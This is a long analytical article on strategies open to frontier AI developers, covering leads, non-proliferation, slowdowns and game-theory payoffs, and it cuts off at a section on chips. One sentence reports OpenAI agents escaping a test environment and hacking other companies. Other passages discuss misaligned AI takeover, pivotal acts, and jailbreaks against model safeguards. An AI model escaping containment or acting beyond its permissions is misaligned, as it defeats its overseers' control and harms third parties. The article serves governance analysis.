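# Strategies open to frontier AI developers: a single-lab lead, non-proliferation, agreed slowdown and enforced prevention

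## The developers, the options and the terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Perhaps ten companies fit that description in December 2026, most of them American or Chinese. Each has to decide how to behave towards the others. It can try to get far ahead, keep the technology in few hands, agree with its rivals to go more slowly, or help governments prevent some kinds of AI through laws or threats.

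The dangers depend on how these companies behave towards each other as well as on the models they build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists four outcomes to avoid: humans losing control of AI, malicious or careless misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of something like a global authoritarian regime. The team thinks racing makes these dangers worse because a hurried developer has less time to notice warning signs. It thinks proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many hands, also makes them worse.

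The choice has become more pressing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up progress by doing the research that produces more capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and gives recursive self-improvement as the main cause.

### The companies

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes the GPT models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta makes Muse Spark, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI makes Grok. SpaceXAI's name comes from the merger of Musk's earlier company xAI with SpaceX. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, TMTPost's Chinese profile of the American AI companies, describes the merger.

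The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. All four have released open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it.

Anthropic is ahead, with OpenAI close behind. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 points, compared with 58 for the leader. The order below the top two changes quickly. Meta and SpaceXAI rejoined the leading group only in August, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*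 (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Google seventh in early September.

### Leads and proliferation

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the same capability. Time is a useful unit because a company three months ahead can give up to three months to safety work and still be first. Test scores are a rough guide at best, since a five-point gap could mean two months or eight, and outsiders can test only the models they can access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos, was still unreleased. The MIRI team lists how to measure an American lead among its open research questions. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

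A decisive lead is one large enough for its holder to determine what rivals can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". Having the best model does not by itself give a company that power. In discussing a hypothetical American state project, the MIRI team treats staying ahead in AI and turning that lead into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties. The second would require a capability that rivals could neither withstand nor copy in time. The team's examples of dangerous new technology include weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, which suggests the scale of capability needed.

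Non-proliferation means keeping the most capable models, and the means to build them, in few hands. Models can spread through theft of their weights or through open release. Some of a model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its outputs. The means to build a model include algorithmic secrets and compute, the computing power used to train and run models, often measured in operations. The obvious worry is that terrorists or rogue states will get these models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a system useless as a weapon can still increase the danger if it helps people do AI research, because each new developer at the frontier is another party that would have to join a pause.

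Non-proliferation limits the number of developers but not how fast they advance. In an agreed slowdown, rival developers make a mutual commitment to limit the pace of capability progress. The companies call this "pacing", and Amodei stresses that it does not mean halting training. Enforced prevention goes further by using law, inspection, sanctions or threats to stop the development of some AI systems, whether or not the developer agrees.

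### The options

For a developer, these strategies differ in whether the company acts alone, with rivals or through governments, and in whether it aims to move first or to stop others from moving.

| | To move first | To stop or slow others |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | Build a single-lab lead | Guard weights, restrict access to the best models, obstruct distillation |
| **With rivals** | Keep a group of developers ahead of everyone outside it | Agreed slowdown |
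| **Through governments** | Join a state-backed national project | Export controls; a ban by law or treaty; threats of sabotage |

Non-proliferation falls into two cells because a company can secure its own weights but needs a government to control chip exports. The agreed slowdown fits its cell a little awkwardly, because a developer that joins one slows its rivals only by accepting the same limit itself.

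Actual proposals tend to fall in more than one cell of the table. The three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* follow the rows fairly closely. In the first, Anthropic acts alone by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support, so acting with rivals is hard to separate from acting through governments. In the third, democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate. Amodei also expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead, which puts the plan partly in the left-hand column.

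AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) describes the scenario that Amodei considers more realistic than a global pause, in which democracies constrain China through security and export measures, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Chinese Communist Party. This would combine non-proliferation with a slowdown, and it might not need an agreement between the two sides.

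Earlier classifications start from governments, and a common one has three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules secure an advantage for trustworthy developers, who use it to build and spread AI that protects against dangerous systems. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to a dominant position. Under a global moratorium, states jointly control large training runs and stop frontier development above some level of capability. The last two strategies correspond to the two cells in the bottom row. Cooperative development spans both columns because it favours some developers and restrains the rest. This classification has no separate strategy for a company acting entirely on its own.

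The MIRI team describes four scenarios. In the one it favours, Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work and later use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Threat of Sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Light-Touch is roughly the present world, where private companies operate with little government intervention. It covers nearly everything in the top two rows of the table, where a company pulls ahead, a company withholds its weights, or rivals make a voluntary agreement. The team has little reason to separate these options, because it expects governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance, but they are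 most of what a developer can choose from next year.

### Two games

Game theory has two simple models of whether rivals can hold back together. In both, developers A and B each choose to race or to slow without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. The outcome of interest is a Nash equilibrium, where neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

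The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing together. A promise to slow does not help unless something enforces it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep theirs.

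The stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust game, comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still prefers to race, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. But if B slows, A now prefers to slow, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. This game has two equilibria, one in which both developers race and one in which both slow. Once both are slowing, neither has a reason to go back to racing, but they may never reach that point if either doubts that the other will slow.

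The payoffs determine how sure A must be that B will slow for slowing to be the better choice. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will slow. Slowing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If slowing alone is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, *p* must be above five-sixths. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for slowing and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is worth one point more however much A trusts B.

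The trust requirement is harder to meet with more than two players. If a single racer spoils the slowdown for everyone, each of the nine developers above needs all eight rivals to hold back. If a developer is 90 per cent sure of each rival independently, the chance that all eight hold back is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 per cent, which is below the one-half threshold.

The two tables differ only in whether a developer prefers to race past a rival that has slowed or to slow alongside it. A company that expects the winner to take the market, and expects to keep control of what it builds, will probably prefer to race, while one that fears losing control of a system it built in a hurry may prefer to slow down too. So which game the developers are in depends partly on what they believe about the danger.

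### The dilemma as developers put it

Most of the American companies' leaders now say they would like a slower pace. Amodei writes that "we must slow the pace" of capability improvement. Altman says progress should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's proposal correct but wanted the details refined, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) counts Musk among the supporters too. Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

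Hardly anyone wants to be the first to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of these companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow unilaterally. Amodei said in December that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but thought it worth trying. A week earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called pausing both infeasible and undesirable, so even the person who has made the most detailed case for slowing distinguishes it from a full stop.

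Companies have made smaller delays on their own. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into at least two other companies.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the usual label, prisoner's dilemma, and explains that AI may be safer if everyone slows together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That explanation fits both tables, because in each one mutual slowing beats mutual racing and slowing alone is the worst result. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed, and developers' public statements don't establish that. A company in either game has reason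 to call for a joint slowdown, since even one that planned to keep racing would gain if its rivals held back. Anthropic's six weeks don't establish it either, because the company wanted the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and it might have done both for its own protection.

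## One developer far ahead of the rest

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both assume that the developers are equals. A developer far enough ahead could escape either game. Its rivals could not catch up quickly whatever they chose, so it could slow down for a while without a promise from anyone else. A lead is also good for business because the best model attracts customers, investors and researchers, and a company can pursue a lead without a treaty or an agreement that competition lawyers would have to approve. This strategy is closer than any other to what a company would have done anyway. That is a reason to examine the case for a lead carefully when a leading company makes it, though it doesn't refute the case.

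Some supporters of a single-lab lead hope it will settle the contest between developers, some want to use it to stop the others, and some want to use the extra time for safety work. Safety work needs a lead of months, while the other two uses need a decisive lead.

### Winning outright

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would have any competition. He thought the answer depended on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Rival technology projects are usually months or a few years apart, so if the takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if it lasts months or years.

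Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its rival and capability, however one measures it, doubles every year. The leader is then 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as its rival. If AI-driven research cuts the doubling time to one month, a three-month lead amounts to three doublings, and the leader is eight times as capable. Recursive self-improvement could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into a decisive one even if the lead in time stays the same. The argument is weak in moving from being eight times as capable to being able to determine what rivals do, since factories, armies and power stations don't double every month.

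A winner might also decline to use its advantage. Bostrom discussed the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and did not use them to take control of the world. He thought an AI in a similar position would be less likely to hold back, because it might lack the internal disagreements and the dislike of gambling that restrain human organisations. If the company has not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what its developers intend, then the winner may be the AI, and the company would lose along with everyone else.

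Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring decisive military superiority, wanted the United States to develop it well before China, and predicted that the US government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. He also thought that a comfortable lead, unlike a close race, would leave room to get safety right.

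Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more cautious version of the national case. The company thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It expects that with Chinese developers close behind, companies will release models faster and with fewer precautions, and governments will avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is well ahead. But it doesn't expect anyone to win permanently, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

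A national lead does not give any particular company a lead. If four American developers are a few weeks apart and all of them are 18 months ahead of China, each one acting alone still has only a few weeks to use. To use the full 18 months, they would have to agree among themselves, which is a different strategy.

### Stopping everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that if a careful developer builds a very powerful AI and keeps it under control, several other groups will be able to build one within a year or two, and a single careless group is enough for a catastrophe. Being first therefore achieves little unless the leader uses its AI to stop the others, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train their models. He uses this example to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would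 have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it.

This strategy requires a lot from an early AI system. The system has to be strong enough to override governments and companies everywhere, and its developer has to trust it enough to order it to do so. The developer would have to reach that level of trust before losing its lead, with whatever safety research it had finished by then.

The best-known objection comes from Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which defines a pivotal act as "a single, large world-changing act" sufficient to turn humanity off a dangerous path. Critch had argued in an earlier post that even intending to carry out such an act does harm. Once rivals learn that a company plans to shut them down by force, they have a reason to hurry, and probably to hide their progress and refuse to cooperate, even if the company never gets far enough ahead to carry out the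 plan. Governments would have the same reason to worry, and some might try to sabotage the leader before it could act.

Critch would rather have many people and institutions each do a part of the job. He admits that this requires more coordination, but thinks it involves less extreme risk-taking. Yudkowsky objected that one of the proposed examples, an "AI immune system", would itself require steps far outside what politics now allows. A commenter on the exchange suggested that perhaps neither man could yet name a route that avoided such steps. If there is no such route, Critch's objection applies to his own alternative as well as to pivotal acts.

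I would put the practical difficulty for a company more simply than either side does.

A company that planned to disable its competitors' computers would have to keep the plan secret from its customers, its staff and its own government. Rivals who suspected the plan would react much as they would if the company had announced it.

### Spending the lead on safety

A more modest idea is to treat the lead as extra time. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic, explored this in 2022 through scenarios about an imaginary company called Magma. Magma expects to build transformative AI within about a year and knows that others are following. It may release a misaligned system if it goes ahead, but a less careful developer may get there first if it waits. A larger lead lets Magma wait longer before others catch up.

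*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives figures for how long the wait would be. Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes five plans, one more than the title lists, and sorts them by how much political will there is to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years |
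| B | The American government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, and the ordering is probably more reliable than the figures. He would still put most effort into Plans C and D, where the people inside AI companies matter most.

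The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a later draft roadmap that adds detail to Plan C. The roadmap assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and a leader willing to give up several months of it. The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research if they could be trusted. At that point it stops adding capability and spends most of the lead on making them trustworthy. It then hands off to the AIs, which do nearly all the work of building their successors and also make the strategic decisions.

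The company pauses that late because better AI does more safety research per month. But it then has a very dangerous model throughout the pause, and its control methods may fail before the pause begins. The roadmap accepts some of this risk to make the time at the end more useful. It says that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", but argues that the other options open to a company with a few months' lead are worse.

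The leader still has rivals after handing over. The roadmap describes four ways this could still end well. The leader could give competitors its alignment method, which works if the method is not too burdensome for them to use, or it could outrun them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. A company that sets out only to buy time for safety may therefore end up trying to win outright or to stop everyone else.

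In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is following a sequence like this: race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, then gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 infers this from the company's behaviour, and Anthropic describes its strategy differently. CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully worked-out plans, but expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when the time comes.

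### Three months out of six

A developer with a large lead can give up part of it to do safety research. Suppose its nearest rival would need six months to match it. If the leader stops all capability work for three months and moves its researchers to safety research while the rival carries on, the leader will still be three months ahead when it resumes. If both then advance at the same speed, the rival will reach each new level three months after the leader does.

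Now suppose that AI has tripled the speed of research at the leading company, and that the rival will get the same boost only when it reaches the leader's present level. The pause then yields as much safety research as nine months did at the old speed, and the leader still has three calendar months of its lead left. But the leader also gives up more capability research than before, because it does nine months' worth instead of 18 before the rival reaches the leader's starting point.

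Finally, suppose the rival already has the boost. It then needs only two months to do the six months of work that separated the two companies. It passes the leader a month before the pause ends, and by the end it is a month ahead.

| Who has tripled research speed | Rival matches the leader's present level in | Safety research done, at the old speed | Position after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 3 months | Leader 3 months ahead |
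| The leader only | 6 months | 9 months | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Both | 2 months | 9 months | Rival 1 month ahead |

The last two rows differ only in the state of the rival, which is what the leader can see least well. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside*, an essay by a Redwood researcher, notes that one developer can hardly tell whether another is far ahead, because important information about capabilities stays private. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that developers can conceal training runs far more easily than states can conceal missile silos.

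Uncertainty about the size of its lead shortens the pause a leader can safely take. If a developer thinks its lead is equally likely to be two, six or ten months, the average is six, but a three-month pause has a one-in-three chance of putting it behind. To be certain of staying ahead, it must pause for less than two months. The roadmap also calls for keeping some of the lead after the handoff, so that the AIs in charge don't have to rush. If the developer reserves a month for that, the safe pause falls to less than one month.

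The threefold figure is a high estimate. The roadmap uses a tripling of research labour to mark the first transformative AI, but experiments also need compute, so progress would speed up by less. Safety research may speed up even less where people have to understand and check the results.

A leader gives up very little by slowing down if its security is poor and its rival advances mainly by stealing its models and methods. The rival then has less to steal, so it slows too. The roadmap calls an early slowdown in that situation basically free.

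Companies have so far given up much less than three months of research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about 8 per cent of a six-month lead, but nearly half of a one-month lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei says this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Unlike during the pause in the example, however, a company that delays a release loses sales while its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. The delay can therefore use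 up most of a commercial lead and leave the research lead nearly intact.

### Pulling the others up

Anthropic's stated reason for staying at the front has more to do with influence than with gaining lead time it could use later. Amodei calls it the "Race to the Top". The idea is that a company shows a responsible practice is workable, and market pressure makes competitors adopt it. He says it does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

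Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy published safety techniques directly.

Amodei admits to "a real tension". He says the method works better for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent from behind, but less powerfully. He had put the advantage more strongly in October, when he replied to a list of Anthropic's conduct drawn up by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The list included $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the remark "you can't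 do safety from second place". In the reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He defended the spending as ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the remark better.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, discusses the admission in the footnote. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and drawing its competitors into both. If a company can also pull others toward better practices from second place, or from a tie for first, it could have much of the good influence while doing less to speed up the race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz also thinks the "top" in Anthropic's race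 to better practices is still far too low, which makes the trade-off worse.

Amodei's own evidence gives Mowshowitz some support. Amodei says he has made his request to recruits since Anthropic's founding in 2021, when it had no product. The recruiting effect seems to need a company good enough that strong candidates weigh its offer against its rivals'. That supports being near the frontier, and "frontier" was also Amodei's word in October. It gives less support to being first, and even less to being six months ahead of everyone else.

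A developer that is behind can also have influence through safety research. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that if the leader is irresponsible, responsible companies that lag should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt. The ai2040 roadmap considers a more extreme option, "self immolation", in which a responsible leader stops adding capability, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety work to pass on to them. Because the company would be sacrificing its lead, this would also be a believable warning to governments. Competitors might not use the work, but the roadmap points out that a company has an incentive to believe they won't. It predicts that chief executives will reject the option anyway.

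### When everyone is the safest winner

All of these arguments depend on who is in front, and any developer can make them about itself. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that AI company leaders in general accept a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but say that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than the competition. The leaders may well be sincere, but developers who each sincerely believe this will keep racing.

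Suppose two developers care only about the chance that AI turns out well for the world. Each puts that chance at 90 per cent if it wins while going slowly, and 70 per cent if the other does. Racing lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. A developer that races beats one that goes slowly, and if both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. Developer A then estimates the chances as follows.

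| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 80% | 65% |
| **A races** | 85% | 75% |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and B reaches the same conclusion because its numbers are the same with the roles reversed. By their own estimates, they end up at 75 per cent when they could have had 80. This is another prisoner's dilemma, though neither is acting out of greed, and at least one of them is wrong to think it would be the safer winner.

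If hurrying subtracts 15 points instead of 5, the top row becomes 80 and 55 and the bottom row 75 and 65. A would now slow down if it were sure that B would too, so the game has become a stag hunt. Racing past a slow rival looks attractive when half the gap between a developer's trust in itself and its trust in the rival exceeds the loss from hurrying. Developers could therefore escape the dilemma by worrying more about haste or by trusting each other more.

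The history of the companies largely resembles the first version. OpenAI's founders, including Musk, wanted a counterweight to Google in 2015, and people who had left OpenAI went on to start Anthropic and xAI. Each new company added a competitor to the race. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic's pursuit of a more durable advantage could likewise lead more companies and nations to race openly and more adversarially. It also argues that Anthropic would improve matters by credibly moving away from racing, depending on how it did so.

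The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a careful company should not simply drop out of the race, because quitting early would lose the fallback he wants if a global pause, his first choice, fails. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the view that companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. His fallback is for the careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause together for the length of their joint lead over the nearest company that won't.

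Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world needs a fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that moderate versions of stopping and speaking out would probably help the fallback too, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Their disagreement depends partly on whether the remaining developers would speed up, slow down or carry on unchanged if a leading company stopped. No frontier leader has stopped for long enough to find out.

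A large lead could also go to the wrong company. *Ten people on the inside* finds it quite plausible that a clear leader would only pay lip service to the danger, and that perhaps ten of its employees would take it seriously, with about 3 per cent of the compute to work with. Measures that help the leader stay ahead would then protect that company. One of the essay's commenters proposes that developers find ways to prove how far ahead they are without revealing how they did it, and promise to yield if a rival proves a large enough lead. OpenAI's charter contains a roughly similar promise. But the commenter finds it very hard to imagine a developer yielding to a leader it considers irresponsible, and perhaps even to one it considers responsible.

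## Keeping advanced AI in few hands

A developer that can't count on staying ahead can still try to keep others from getting what it has built. A company in third place can guard its weights and turn away suspicious customers just as well as the leader can, and it doesn't need to know the size of anyone's lead to do so.

Some people who want to keep advanced AI in few hands worry that terrorists and criminals might use a strong model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Others want to keep a rival state behind. When Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a non-proliferation policy in March 2025, they aimed it only at malicious users. For rivalry between great powers, they proposed threats of sabotage. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), describes the non-proliferation policy's three pillars: tracking advanced chips so that they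 don't spread, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that make a model less useful to attackers. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States, with misuse by attackers second.

### Locking up the weights

Most leading American models are closed, which means the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers see only the answers. The company can watch for misuse, refuse requests and switch the model off, but it loses all these powers if it publishes the weights. A company can also withhold a model from customers altogether. Outsiders then can't misuse it or learn from its answers, but the company loses the sales, and a rival can still build an equally good model independently.

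A thief who copies the files containing a model's weights gets the whole model without paying for the training. Copying a trillion weights of one byte each takes 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the company limits the machines that hold the weights to sending out 100 kilobytes a second, the copy takes almost four months, and the company may detect the theft in that time. The limit is harder to set on machines that also serve millions of customers, because their ordinary traffic is much heavier.

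In the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery, and defined five levels of security. The lowest level stops amateurs. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need government help to reach the highest, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the law to require strong weight security, regular test attacks, and cooperation with the government against major threats.

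Companies already have good reason to protect their model weights, their most valuable asset, from competitors and criminals. They have less reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, particularly if each extra check slows down researchers who use the weights every day. Weight security also can't stop an employee from taking knowledge of how to build the model to another company.

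### Refusing distillation

A rival can use distillation to gain a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The rival asks the model a large number of questions that cover the abilities it wants, such as repairing software or planning a long task, and trains its own model on the good answers. This is much cheaper than developing the abilities from scratch, because the original developer has already done the trial and error.

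In its *2028* paper, Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, and says this gives them near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. Amodei said in July that distillation can't make Chinese models equal to the best American ones, but can bring them within a few months of those models.

Distillers are hard to detect because they look like busy customers. Suppose one account in 10,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about a hundred honest accounts for every distiller it catches. The company can ask flagged customers to prove who they are, or look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, but a distiller who loses one account can open another.

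Developers would probably catch more distillers if they shared information, and Anthropic wants the government to make sharing easier. It also wants legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt.

### Mythos, Fable and the Commerce Department

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find flaws in software and chain them together without human help, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

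Anthropic reported in May that Firefox's developers, using the model, had fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. Some of that increase may have come from searching harder. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The defensive purpose was not obvious to everyone. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who likened the situation to sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun.

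On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Everyone could use Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had held back this release for months, giving up some of its commercial lead.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, it said this was necessary to ensure compliance.

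Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain security tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

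Anthropic could comply with the order within hours because the models were closed. If it had published the weights, no one could have recalled them. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, the defenders for whom Anthropic had reserved it. A rule based on nationality works better for chips crossing a border than for an online service, whose operator may not know which customers are foreign.

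The order also took the decision about access away from Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but only on the grounds of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order came without a published explanation, so outsiders could not check whether it met those conditions.

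Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards resisting jailbreaks and on approved organisations not sharing their access.

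### An open model with less hacking knowledge

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't vet who uses them, but it can choose what to train the model on. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, having removed cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

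Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement. That is a real sacrifice for a company that competes on capability, but the model it published was still far better at hacking than its last one. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a company can't remove from a model meant for programmers. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

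The alternative is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the quality of this training varies a lot. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Even good refusal training gives limited protection in an open model because users can remove it, whereas leaving knowledge out is probably harder to undo.

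### Controlling the chips

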